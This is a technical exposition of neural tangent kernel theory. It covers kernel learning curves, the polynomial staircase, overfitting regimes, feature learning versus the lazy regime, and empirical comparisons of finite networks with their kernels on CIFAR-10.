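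### A target with frequencies 1, 2 and 3

In this example, the inputs are distributed uniformly over the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and the noise-free target is the sum of three harmonics, of frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Each harmonic has mean square 1, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 3. Without biases, the NTK's eigenvalues at these frequencies are 0.1, 0.0086 and 0. With biases initialized at zero and beta = 1, they are 0.133, 0.0086 and 0.00028. The formula gives the following values.

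| Examples | Share of frequency 1, with biases | Share of frequency 2, with biases | Share of frequency 3, with biases | Test error, with biases | Test error, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.08 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.006 | 1.16 |

Without biases, the learned share of frequency 3 is zero for every n, so the error never falls below 1. It stays above 1 because the network fits the frequency-3 part of the labels with other frequencies, which give wrong predictions between the training points. Canatar and colleagues show that target components with a zero eigenvalue act like label noise in this way. At 10,000 examples, the missing component contributes 1 to the error, and fitting it with other frequencies adds 0.16.

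With biases, the error tends to zero, but the number of examples this takes depends on beta. The network learns half of the frequency-3 component after about 1,100 examples at beta = 1 and after about 31,000 at beta = 0.1, because the eigenvalue there is a hundred times smaller.

With only ten examples, both errors are slightly above 3, so the networks do worse than always predicting zero. Simon and colleagues show that the first examples increase the error on any component whose eigenvalue is less than Σλ_i² / (2 Σλ_i). With few examples, the regression wrongly fits such a component with components that have larger eigenvalues.

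### The polynomial staircase

In high dimensions the network learns the frequencies in distinct stages. There are about d^l / l! harmonics of frequency l, and the sum of their eigenvalues hardly changes with d, so each eigenvalue shrinks like 1/d^l. Moving up one frequency therefore divides the eigenvalue by a number of order d, and for most n the constant c falls in one of the gaps between eigenvalues. Frequencies whose eigenvalues are above c then have shares near 1, and the rest have shares near 0.

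Bordelon and colleagues work out the test error in the limit where the number of examples is n = α d^p, with p fixed and d growing. The regression learns all frequencies below p, its error at frequency p falls like 1/α² when α is large, and it learns nothing at higher frequencies. In 100 dimensions there are 100 harmonics of frequency 1, 5,049 of frequency 2 and 171,600 of frequency 3, so a general cubic target needs hundreds of thousands of examples. In their experiments with 30-dimensional inputs, networks started to learn a target of frequency 2 only after about 200 examples, and did not learn one of frequency 4 in the range tested.

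Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei and their coauthors proved the staircase. Their theorem, as summarised in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026), is that with about d^p examples, a kernel of this type recovers at most the best polynomial approximation of degree p. The kernel's function space may contain good approximations to every continuous function, but this does not help at realistic sample sizes. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) points out, the part of the target above the current degree adds its own error and also acts as noise on the part the regression is learning. A shallow ReLU network without biases has no steps at frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on.

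An extreme case is the parity function on inputs with d coordinates of ±1, the product of all the coordinates. These inputs all have the same length, so the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. Simon and colleagues use the exact law and the ordering of the eigenvalues to show that, for odd d, reaching a squared error ε takes at least 2^(d−1) (1 − sqrt(ε)) examples. For d = 21 and ε = 0.25, this is at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

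The staircase is derived for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Images are distributed very differently, and the formula predicts faster learning when its eigenvalues are computed from the images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues add that networks can also learn faster than the staircase predicts through feature learning, or through an architecture with locality and weight sharing.

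### Convergence rates with early stopping

With noisy labels, it is best to stop training before the network fits them exactly. Simon and colleagues treat stopping at time t as regression with a ridge proportional to 1/t. While this ridge dominates, c depends on the training time and hardly on n, so extra examples barely change the test error. They use this to explain an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, in which networks stopped after the same number of steps had similar test errors for very different training-set sizes.

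The formula also shows how quickly the error can fall. Suppose the target lies in the NTK's function space and has norm B. The missing part of the target, the sum of (1 − s_i)² v_i², is at most c B²/4. The noise adds about σ²/n for each learned component. The eigenvalue at frequency l is of order l^(−d), and there are about l^(d−1) harmonics up to frequency l, so about c^(−(d−1)/d) components have eigenvalues above c. The two errors are therefore of order

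c and c^(−(d−1)/d) / n

They balance at c of order n^(−d/(2d−1)), so the excess error, beyond the unavoidable σ², falls at the rate

n^(−d/(2d−1))

The exponent is 2/3 on the circle and 0.53 in ten dimensions, and it approaches 1/2 as d grows. Halving the excess error takes 2.8 times as many examples on the circle and 3.7 times as many in ten dimensions. The rate means less in high dimensions, because the NTK's function space is then so small that it excludes even a single ReLU unit.

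Several 2026 results extend such guarantees to gradient descent on finite networks. Zhou and colleagues describe the kernel by a number γ, which is (d − 1)/d for the ReLU network's NTK, and the target by a number that is 1/2 if the target is assumed only to lie in the function space. For such targets their rate is n^(−1/(1+γ)), which matches the rate above when γ = (d − 1)/d, and no method can guarantee a better one. However, the theorem requires a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. The eigenvalues of the kernels for these smooth activations fall faster than any power of l, so γ can be taken as close to zero as one likes. As γ approaches zero, the rate approaches 1/n, but for a much smaller set of targets, and the required width approaches n^5. An earlier result that Zhou and colleagues list for shallow smooth networks needs a width of only about d^5 n.

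For ReLU networks, the guarantees are weaker or require more width, because the known bound on the gap between network and kernel shrinks more slowly as the width grows. El Khoury and colleagues prove error bounds for shallow ReLU networks with biases and early stopping. To do so, they set the trained network's output to zero on the rare random draws for which the network might leave the kernel regime.

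### Fitting noisy labels exactly

If training continues until the network fits every label, it also fits the noise. In the formula, the factor n / (n − sum of s_i²) then multiplies σ². Suppose the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α). For large n, the sum of s_i² approaches (1 − 1/α) n, so the factor approaches α. The NTK has α = d/(d − 1), and the predicted excess error from noise is

σ² / (d − 1)

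The conjugate kernel has α = (d + 2)/(d − 1), which gives an error from noise of 3σ²/(d − 1). Fitting noise therefore adds more error with the smoother kernel, because each noisy label affects predictions farther away. In a fixed dimension, this error does not go to zero as the number of samples grows.

The constant in the formula is only approximate in low dimensions. With β = 1 and zero-initialized biases, the NTK on the circle joins neighbouring training points by nearly straight lines when n is large. At a fraction u of the way between two points, the noise contributes σ² [(1 − u)² + u²] to the test error, which averages 2σ²/3 over u. The formula gives σ², which is 50% too large, but it correctly predicts that the noise contribution does not vanish as n grows.

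Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove this for a wide class of kernels and data distributions. They show that overfitting with the NTK of a ReLU network of any fixed depth, with zero-initialized biases, is inconsistent in any fixed dimension. A method is consistent if its excess error tends to zero as n grows. The result holds even if the network doesn't fit the labels perfectly, as long as its training error stays below σ² by a constant fraction and its norm is not much larger than that of the smallest-norm interpolant. Kernel gradient descent always meets the norm condition.

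Their theorem for the whole sphere also implies that overfitting is certain to do harm once the training time exceeds order n^(d/(d−1)), with time measured for gradient descent on the average squared error. The best stopping time is of order n^(d/(2d−1)). For 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, ignoring constants, these times are about 28,000 and 130.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish three kinds of overfitting. In benign overfitting the predictor is right almost everywhere, in tempered overfitting it is roughly right but clearly worse, and in catastrophic overfitting it is wrong everywhere. The NTK's overfitting is tempered when the dimension is fixed and can become benign when the dimension grows with the number of examples.

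The reason is that the nonlinear part of the kernel acts as a ridge. Two random inputs of length 1 in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and near u = 0 the bias-free NTK is approximately 1/π + u. On the diagonal it is 2. When n is proportional to d, its kernel matrix is therefore close to

1/π + (the matrix of inner products) + (1 − 1/π) I

This is the matrix of linear regression with a constant term and a ridge of about 0.68, although training applied no ridge. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues describe the fitted function as a linear part that generalizes plus a narrow spike at each training input. The spikes fit the leftover noise, and a new input almost never lands on one.

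The overfitting is harmless only if n also lies well between two steps of the staircase. With n = d^1.5, there are many more examples than linear functions and many fewer than quadratic ones, and the formula gives an excess error of about 0.19σ² for d = 100 and 0.02σ² for d = 10,000. The noise adds more error near a step, where n is comparable to the number of harmonics of some frequency. In the ten-dimensional example without biases, it adds 0.38σ² at 10 examples, 0.64σ² at 100 and 0.20σ² at 1,000.

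Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove benign overfitting for finite shallow networks whose hidden weights are trained by gradient flow. The dimension has to grow, but only logarithmically. They state that the result holds for every bounded target, which cannot be right because their network has no biases. For example, the sign of the first coordinate is an odd function bounded by 1, but the network's best approximation to it is linear and leaves a mean squared error of 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 in high dimensions. The result can hold only for targets without the odd frequencies that the network cannot represent.

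Haas and colleagues argue that smoothness matters more than dimension, since a function can fit noise harmlessly in any dimension if its spikes are narrow enough. Adding a very narrow kernel to an ordinary one produces such spikes, because the narrow kernel's matrix is almost a multiple of the identity and so acts as a ridge. For a wide network, the same effect comes from adding a small, fast oscillation to the activation:

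ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100 z + π/4)

Haas and colleagues trained shallow networks of width 20,000 on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the one with the oscillation fitted all 15 labels and came close to the best possible test error. They conclude that two kernels with the same function space can have very different test errors.

### A bound computed from the labels

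The eigenvalue formula requires the target's coefficients, which nobody knows in practice. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues proposed a bound that needs only the training data, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It applies to a shallow ReLU network that trains only its hidden weights and fits the labels. Let H be the kernel matrix with entries (1/2)(x·x') k_0(x, x'), which corresponds to this training with the scaling sqrt(1/m). For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, the average test loss is, with high probability, at most

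sqrt( 2 y·H^-1 y / n )

plus a smaller term that shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), up to logarithms. The quantity y·H^-1 y is the squared norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the labels. If the labels come from a function of norm B, it never exceeds B², and the bound falls like B sqrt(2/n).

The bound separates learnable labels from random ones. If each label is +1 or −1 at random, the average of y·H^-1 y is the sum of the diagonal entries of H^-1. This sum is at least 2n because every diagonal entry of H is 1/2. The bound is therefore typically at least 2, while the loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. This is correct, because random labels cannot be predicted.

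The bound also reflects the missing frequencies. For labels cos 3φ at n evenly spaced points on the circle, with n odd, the bound for a bias-free network is about 2 sqrt(n). It grows with more data because the fit uses ever higher frequencies. With biases that start at zero and the lifted input rescaled to length 1, the bound is about 13.3/sqrt(n), which falls below 1 after about 180 examples. For labels cos lφ, this second bound is about 4.4 l/sqrt(n). Basri and colleagues had already noted that it grows in proportion to the frequency.

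A small amount of label noise makes the bound useless. If a fraction p of ±1 labels is flipped at random, the noise alone contributes at least 4 sqrt(p(1 − p)) to the bound, which reaches 1 when about 7% of the labels are wrong. With that much noise, a network in high dimensions may still predict well, and an early-stopped network may do so in any dimension, but the bound does not guarantee either.

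The bound can be far too pessimistic even for clean labels. With 1,000 evenly spaced points from cos 3φ, the bound for the network with biases is 0.42, but the largest error of the kernel regression is about 0.00004, because the regression is nearly a straight line between neighbouring points. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that deep learning theory in general should favour average-case predictions over worst-case bounds.

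Like other early results for the kernel regime, the bound also requires an enormous width. The conditions that Basri and colleagues restate from the same 2019 paper imply a width that grows at least as fast as n^8. For a network of ordinary width, y·H^-1 y can still serve as a rough measure of how hard the labels are for the kernel, but the theorem does not bound the network's test error.

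## What feature learning adds to the fixed kernels

In the kernel regime, the kernel is fixed before training, so the test error depends on how well it happens to suit the target. A network whose hidden units move during training can adapt its kernel to the target. Whether the units move depends on the output scale as well as the width.

### The scale of the output

Write the bias-free shallow network as

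f(x) = (α/m) × [ a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x) ]

where α is a constant called the output multiplier. Setting α = sqrt(2m) gives the usual factor sqrt(2/m), and setting α = 1 makes the output a plain average over the units.

In the earlier example with one training input x_1 of length 1, target 1 and a starting output of zero, the same calculation now gives these changes in a unit that is on at x_1:

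change in a_j = ReLU(w_j·x_1) / α

change in w_j = a_j x_1 / α

For a fixed α, the relative change in the weights does not depend on the width. At α = 100 the weights move by about 1%, and the kernel stays nearly constant. At α = 1 they have to move by an amount comparable to their starting size, so the kernel changes and the calculation is only a rough guide. Wide networks normally end up in the kernel regime because α = sqrt(2m) grows with the width m.

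Chizat and colleagues prove the general version for smooth models that start at zero. Over a fixed training time, the parameters move by an amount of order 1/α and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearised model. For a smooth shallow network with a random starting function, they bound the relative change in the derivatives by a quantity of order

1/sqrt(m) + 1/α

The first term comes from the starting function and the second from the targets. Any multiplier that grows with the width, even as slowly as m^(1/4), therefore eventually leads to the kernel regime, while a constant multiplier may not. Larger starting weights have a similar effect. A ReLU unit's output scales with both its output weight and its hidden weights, so making all the starting weights ten times larger is equivalent to making α a hundred times larger.

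Experimenters who vary α have to adjust the learning rate too. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) divides it by α², because otherwise networks take steps that are too big when α is large and train too slowly when α is small. Common training choices can also take a network out of the kernel regime at fixed α. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that a large learning rate or momentum moved a network of width 5,000 further from its initialization, and that smaller initial weights made the linear approximation fail more easily.

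### Wide networks whose units move

With α = 1 and a learning rate proportional to m, a network has a different infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit. The network is an average over its units, so only the distribution of the pairs (a, w) matters. Training moves this distribution according to a partial differential equation. At infinite width the starting function is zero everywhere, because it is an average of terms with mean zero. The kernel has the same two parts as the initial NTK, but each part is an average over the current units, so the kernel changes as the units move.

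Fang and colleagues point out that the training loss is convex in the distribution, since the output is linear in it. Convexity alone does not guarantee success, because gradient descent can only move units gradually. Proofs that training succeeds rely on additional conditions, such as random noise in the updates, which keeps some units near every possible weight.

Several groups published the mean-field limit for shallow networks in 2018. Greg Yang and Edward Hu later worked out a scaling for networks of any depth, the maximal update parameterization, in which the hidden activations also change during training by an amount that does not vanish with width. Residual networks involve a similar choice of how to scale with depth. Scaling each layer's contribution by 1/depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while scaling by 1/sqrt(depth) makes it diffuse randomly. Simon and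 colleagues (2026) say it is not yet clear which of these two limits is more important to study.

Chizat and colleagues showed the contrast by training a "student" of 20 ReLU units on 15 points from the unit circle, with targets from a "teacher" network of three units, and varying the size of the starting weights. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues repeated the demonstration with 200 student units and varied α instead. At α = 0.1 the student's weights grew and gathered around the three teacher directions. At α = 30 the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. The usual factor sqrt(2/m) corresponds to α = 20 at this width, so the run at α = 30 is close to ordinary kernel scaling.

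The difference affects test error in high dimensions. With a three-unit teacher in 100 dimensions, Chizat and colleagues found that a factor of 1/sqrt(m) gave high test error as the student grew wider, while a factor of 1/m kept it close to zero. Overfitting does not fully explain this. In another run, a student of 50 units had a higher error with large starting weights than with small ones, even though it saw fresh examples at every step and so could not overfit.

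### Targets that no fixed features can fit cheaply

These experiments leave open whether a better kernel could close the gap. For particular targets, separation theorems show that none can, because the theorems cover every set of features chosen without knowledge of the target.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, take a single ReLU unit as the target, ReLU(w*·x + b*), with Gaussian inputs, a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. The learner combines r features from a fixed distribution, with coefficients u_1, …, u_r. For some w* and b*, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires, with high probability,

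r × (the largest |u_i|) ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must therefore grow exponentially with the dimension. The theorem covers random units, the gradient features behind the NTK, and kernel functions centred on the training inputs.

The proof uses a zigzag wave along one direction, which is a sum of about 6d² ReLU units and a constant. Waves in randomly chosen directions have almost no correlation with any one fixed function, so a modest set of features cannot fit most of them. If the features could fit every ReLU unit in such a wave, they could also fit the wave, so there must be at least one unit they cannot fit.

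The theorem concerns very high accuracy. Dividing the target by d³ gives a weight vector of length 1 and turns the error threshold into 1/(50 d⁶), which is 2 × 10^-8 in ten dimensions. A kernel can easily approximate a ReLU unit to low accuracy. For Gaussian inputs and no bias, polynomials of degree at most 2 capture 97.7% of the unit's mean square with only about d²/2 features. Higher accuracy takes many more features, because the error left after degree p falls like p^(-3/2). Reducing the error by a factor of eight requires quadrupling the degree, which raises the number of features from roughly d^p to d^(4p).

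The bound also requires limited coefficients and a specially chosen bias. *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks* (2021) removes both conditions and still finds that fixed features need exponentially many terms, although a network of width 1 represents the target exactly.

A separation also needs a learner that succeeds. Earlier proofs that gradient descent can learn a single ReLU unit assumed no bias, but Yehudai and Shamir's hard targets have one. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) partly closed this gap. Under mild assumptions, a single unit with a trainable bias reaches the target with probability 1 − e^(−cd) for some constant c > 0. In other cases it fails about half the time. One such target is active only near the edge of a ball of inputs. If the trained unit's active region misses this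 area, the gradient contains no information about the target's direction. When the inputs are uniform over the ball, the resulting error is small because the target is almost zero on average. The error is larger if half of the inputs lie near the edge.

Parity targets give a stronger separation. Each target is the product of k of the d input coordinates, which are all ±1. When the inputs are uniform over all sign patterns, the possible targets are orthonormal, so the shares of each target that kernel regression learns from n examples add up to at most n. With d = 50 and k = 5 there are 2,118,760 possible targets, so 10,000 examples give an average share below 0.5% for any fixed kernel.

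Gradient descent does not automatically do better, because no single coordinate is correlated with the label. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) therefore mix in inputs whose coordinates have mean 1/2. On these inputs, the average of a coordinate times the label is (1/2)^(k−1) if the coordinate is in the product and (1/2)^(k+1) if it is not, a fourfold difference. In their model, a linear term first picks out the relevant coordinates, and another component then outputs their product, so gradient descent reaches zero error. Every kernel of reasonable size does only slightly better than always predicting zero.

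They also prove that this slight advantage is necessary when the network's output starts at zero. If gradient descent succeeds in that setting, the tangent kernel at initialization must beat the zero prediction by at least an inverse-polynomial margin. Training then increases an advantage that the kernel already had.

The condition on the starting output is essential. In a second problem, most inputs are uniform with parity labels, but a fraction p of them are copies of one input that is +1 on the relevant coordinates and −1 elsewhere, with random labels. The relevant coordinates can be identified from their means, but no coordinate correlates with the labels. A model that starts by predicting −1 everywhere has errors of one sign, so its first gradient step depends on these means and moves the relevant weights four times as far as the others. One step is enough to reduce the error to p. Any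 kernel of polynomial size that does not depend on the input distribution has only an exponentially small advantage over predicting zero.

These models have the product of the selected coordinates built into their architecture, so the theorems do not show that an ordinary shallow ReLU network would learn the same targets. Results closer to ordinary networks concern targets that depend on a few directions, such as g(v·x) for an unknown vector v. The NTK treats all directions alike, so it must learn such a target degree by degree, as it would a general polynomial. In 100 dimensions, v has only 100 unknown coordinates, but a target of frequency 3 along v is as hard for the kernel to learn as any of the 171,600 harmonics of that frequency. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that, for Gaussian inputs, networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernels do, because the hidden weights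 grow along the relevant directions.

### Two norms for the same network

A network can fit the training data in many ways, and training leads to different fits in the kernel and feature-learning regimes. In the kernel regime, training from zero leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights if only those weights train, or the smallest sum of squared parameter changes if all the parameters train.

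For units that move during training, weight decay instead penalises a sum of absolute values, the sum of |a_j| |w_j| over the units, often called the F1 norm. This is because multiplying a_j by a positive number and dividing w_j by the same number does not change the function. Among these rescalings, the penalty (a_j² + |w_j|²)/2 is smallest when |a_j| = |w_j|, where it equals |a_j| |w_j|.

The two norms differ most for a single ReLU unit of size 1. Its F1 norm is 1. Fixed units have to approximate it by spreading the output weight over many units with similar directions. In ten dimensions, only a fraction of about 1.3 × 10^-10 of randomly directed units lie within 0.1 radians of a given direction. In a network that averages its units, spreading the output weight evenly over these units gives an average squared output weight of about 8 × 10^9. This average grows without limit as the approximation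 becomes exact, which is why single units lie outside the kernel's function space in most dimensions.

Small starting weights have a similar effect without weight decay, and one simple model has an exact formula. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own hidden weight and output weight, and their product acts as that coordinate's coefficient z. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, use such networks to study training in two stages. In each stage, training picks the fit with the smallest sum of

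q(z) = (h/4) × [ 1 − sqrt(1 + u²) + u arcsinh(u) ], where u = 2z/h

over the coordinates. The scale h grows with the square of the starting weights. For large h, q(z) is close to z²/(2h), a squared norm. For small h it is nearly proportional to |z|, apart from a logarithm.

Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 2. Large starting weights give the coefficients (0.8, 0.4), and the limit of small weights gives (1, 0), which uses only the first coordinate. At h = 0.01 the coefficients are (0.975, 0.049), so they approach the sparse solution slowly.

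For ReLU networks on regression problems, theorists know much less about which fit training selects. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study mean-field networks trained with weight decay and a small amount of random noise. They prove that as the noise goes to zero, the learned function becomes piecewise linear and the infinitely many hidden units line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs. For n training inputs in a fixed dimension d, P grows like n^d, so the bound is loose for most data. However, it holds for general training data and any strength of weight decay, whereas earlier results needed special data, such as mutually perpendicular inputs.

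### Interpolation on a line

For one-dimensional inputs with biases, the two preferences give different curves. A unit a_j ReLU(w_j x + b_j) changes the slope of f by a_j |w_j| at its switching point. If weight decay applies to the weights but not the biases, the penalty is essentially the integral of |f''|, the total change of slope. This penalty allows a bend at a single point. The kernel for training only the output weights penalises the integral of f''² when the bias scale is large, which spreads the bend out.

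If weight decay also applies to the biases, the penalty for a change of slope at position t is sqrt(1 + t²) times the size of the change. Suppose the inputs are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the targets come from |x|, and the linear part of the function is not penalized. To fit the targets, the slope has to change by at least 2 in total, and the penalty is smallest when the whole change happens at t = 0. The solution is therefore |x| itself, whose only kink is at a point where there is no training input.

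The table compares the predictions at x = 0, taking the kernels in the limit of a large bias scale. It also gives the results when the targets come from x² instead.

| Target | True value at 0 | Output weights only (cubic spline) | NTK (straight lines between points) | Smallest sum of unit sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x² | 0 | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The penalty that favours few kinks recovers |x| exactly and does worst on the smooth curve. Neither norm is better in general.

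These are the exact minimisers of each penalty, but training may not reach them. For noisy gradient descent with weight decay, an earlier theorem, which Liang and colleagues extend, guarantees only that the fitted curve has at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs.

### Kernels that change

Kernel theorists have two main replies. The first is to correct the infinite-width kernel for finite width. In the Bayesian setting, a finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel. The training data make some of these kernels more probable than others, so the posterior favours hidden weights that suit the target. This adaptation disappears at infinite width, where there is only one kernel. Simon and colleagues describe a line of work that starts from the solvable Gaussian process and calculates the adaptation at finite width.

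The second reply is to let the kernel depend on the data. The arc-cosine formulas show how much this can help. Suppose training stretches the distribution of the hidden weights by a factor s along a direction v and leaves it Gaussian. This changes the distribution of w·x in the same way as multiplying the coordinate of x along v by s, so the conjugate kernel is k_1 evaluated at the stretched inputs. For typical unit inputs in 100 dimensions and s = 10, this coordinate contributes about half of the stretched input's squared length. Relative to the size of the kernel, the weight on a quadratic function along v rises by a factor of roughly 2,500. In their review, Lavie and colleagues likewise describe the feature-learning regime in terms of a kernel that adapts to the target, and add that the gain in sample efficiency can be large when the starting kernel suits the task poorly.

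Part of this adaptation needs no labels. Malach and colleagues show that if gradient descent on a squared loss succeeds from any initialization, some kernel built from the inputs alone does at least slightly better than predicting zero. This kernel is the average of the network's tangent kernels over the course of training with every label set to zero.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the tangent kernel through training without assuming it stays constant. They prove that, under squared loss and gradient flow, the change in the outputs at new inputs is a fixed matrix times the change in the outputs at the training inputs. In their test, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's starting size, and the predicted and actual changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991, with a relative error of 16.5%. The matrix depends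 on the kernel's entire path, which the labels influence, so the theorem describes a training run after it has happened and does not predict the outcome in advance as the fixed NTK does.

### When a fixed kernel should win

A fixed kernel should do well when the target doesn't depend mainly on a few directions, or when the starting kernel already favours the target. The smooth curve in the table is one example. Diagonal linear networks give another, since a preference for sparse solutions helps only if few coordinates matter. If the target depends a little on every coordinate, a preference for a small squared norm works better. Anguita and colleagues find that an intermediate starting scale can work better than either a very small or a very large one. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mario Geiger and coauthors as evidence that the tangent kernel can outperform gradient descent on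 the network.

A kernel can also benefit from features that a network learned earlier. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means continuing to train it on a new task, takes place close to the linear regime. The formula for diagonal networks shows how the first task can help with the second. Suppose the first stage starts from small weights of equal size in both layers, with c = 0.01 in Anguita and colleagues' measure of their size, and the output weights are reset to zero before the second stage. The second-stage penalty on a coefficient of 1 is then 1.8 if the first task did not use that coordinate, and 0.23 if the first task gave it a coefficient of 1.

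## Finite trained networks measured against their kernels

Kernel theory describes networks that are infinitely wide, or far wider than those in ordinary use. To see how well it applies to ordinary networks, experimenters train one and run regression with its kernel on the same data. They can compare the two models' test errors at a fixed amount of data, their learning curves (how the error falls as the data grow), or the functions they learn. They can also examine the mechanism by checking whether the tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Agreement on one measure does not guarantee agreement on another.

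Most direct comparisons of finite trained networks with their kernels date from 2020 to 2023 and used small image classifiers. Their accuracies are now outdated, but the gaps between network and kernel are still relevant to the theory.

### Test error on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ran regression with the matching infinite-width kernels on the same 45,000 images. The fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 2,048 units. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. Some also had pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer. All the networks had small random biases. The base case used squared error, no weight decay, and a learning rate small enough for the linearised network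 to converge.

| Test accuracy (%) | One network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | Conjugate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 to 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 to 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7 to 60.7 | 67.3 to 71.3 | 66.6 to 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3 to 80.6 | 84.1 to 85.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The ranges cover two ways of placing the width factor, in the starting weights or in front of the sum.

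A single fully connected network was more than 10 points less accurate than its kernel, mainly because a trained network keeps part of its random initial function. Averaging 64 networks, which divides the variance by 64, brought the accuracy up to the kernel's. Subtracting the initial function from a single network closed about half of the gap. The other half probably came from the finite network's kernel, which also varies with the initialisation. Linearised networks, whose kernels cannot change during training, behaved the same way. A single one reached 43 to 49%, and the average of 64 reached about 58%. The gap between one network and the kernel is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

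Weight decay and large steps both take a network out of the kernel regime. Large steps push it into a flatter region of the loss, where its kernel is different. Weight decay alone added 2 percentage points when the width factor was in the starting weights and 8 when the factor multiplied the weights instead. The same penalty acts differently because the weights differ in size, and Lee and colleagues remove the difference by multiplying each layer's penalty by the layer's width. Weight decay, large steps and early stopping together gave 55.3 to 55.4%, still below the kernels.

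Random crops and flips of the training images reversed this result, with the fully connected networks reaching 67.4 to 69.4% and the best kernel 62.4%. Each extra image enlarges the kernel matrix, so Lee and colleagues had to run separate regressions on differently altered copies of the data and average the predictions.

Convolutional networks reuse the same filter at every position in the image. Without pooling, this reuse doesn't improve the infinite-width kernel, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a network can exploit it only far from the kernel regime. Consistent with this, with the width factor in front, weight decay and early stopping raised an unpooled network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, well above its kernel's 66.8%.

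Pooled networks were more accurate than their kernels even in the base case. Subtracting the starting function to reduce variance added only about 1 point, so variance does not explain the gap. After more than 10 million steps, the linearised versions had still fitted less than 90% of the training images, and their test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling makes the kernel matrix about 1,000 times worse conditioned, which slows training with a fixed kernel by the same factor. The real networks fitted the data much faster, so their kernels must have changed. Poor conditioning also accounts for part of the accuracy gap, since whitening the images, which evens out the variance of different pixel patterns, raised the pooled kernels to between 83.2% and 83.5%, within 1 to 2 points of the networks.

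With a tuned ridge for each kernel, the conjugate kernel usually did slightly better than the NTK on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. For the fully connected network, the difference was at most 0.6 points, about the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images, but the pattern held across many settings. Training the hidden weights therefore brought no benefit as long as the kernel stayed fixed.

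### How the error falls with more data

Which of two models has the lower test error can depend on the size of the training set, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared whole learning curves. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, its tangent kernel at initialisation, and the infinite-width NTK, all with the same optimiser and early stopping. For all three, the test error fell roughly like n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples.

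| Model | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| The network's own kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data, and this held across training settings. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and cutting it to a tenth gave 0.262. The network also stayed ahead when trained with full batches, without momentum, or without early stopping. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that this happens for every task. They ran the comparison on two-class image problems, where kernel regression on large datasets was computationally feasible.

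These results do not contradict the infinite-width theorems, which apply when the width is much larger than the number of examples. In most practical networks, the width is much smaller than the number of examples. As width grows on a fixed dataset, the network must eventually match the kernel, so where the kernel performs worse than the finite network, extra width must eventually hurt performance.

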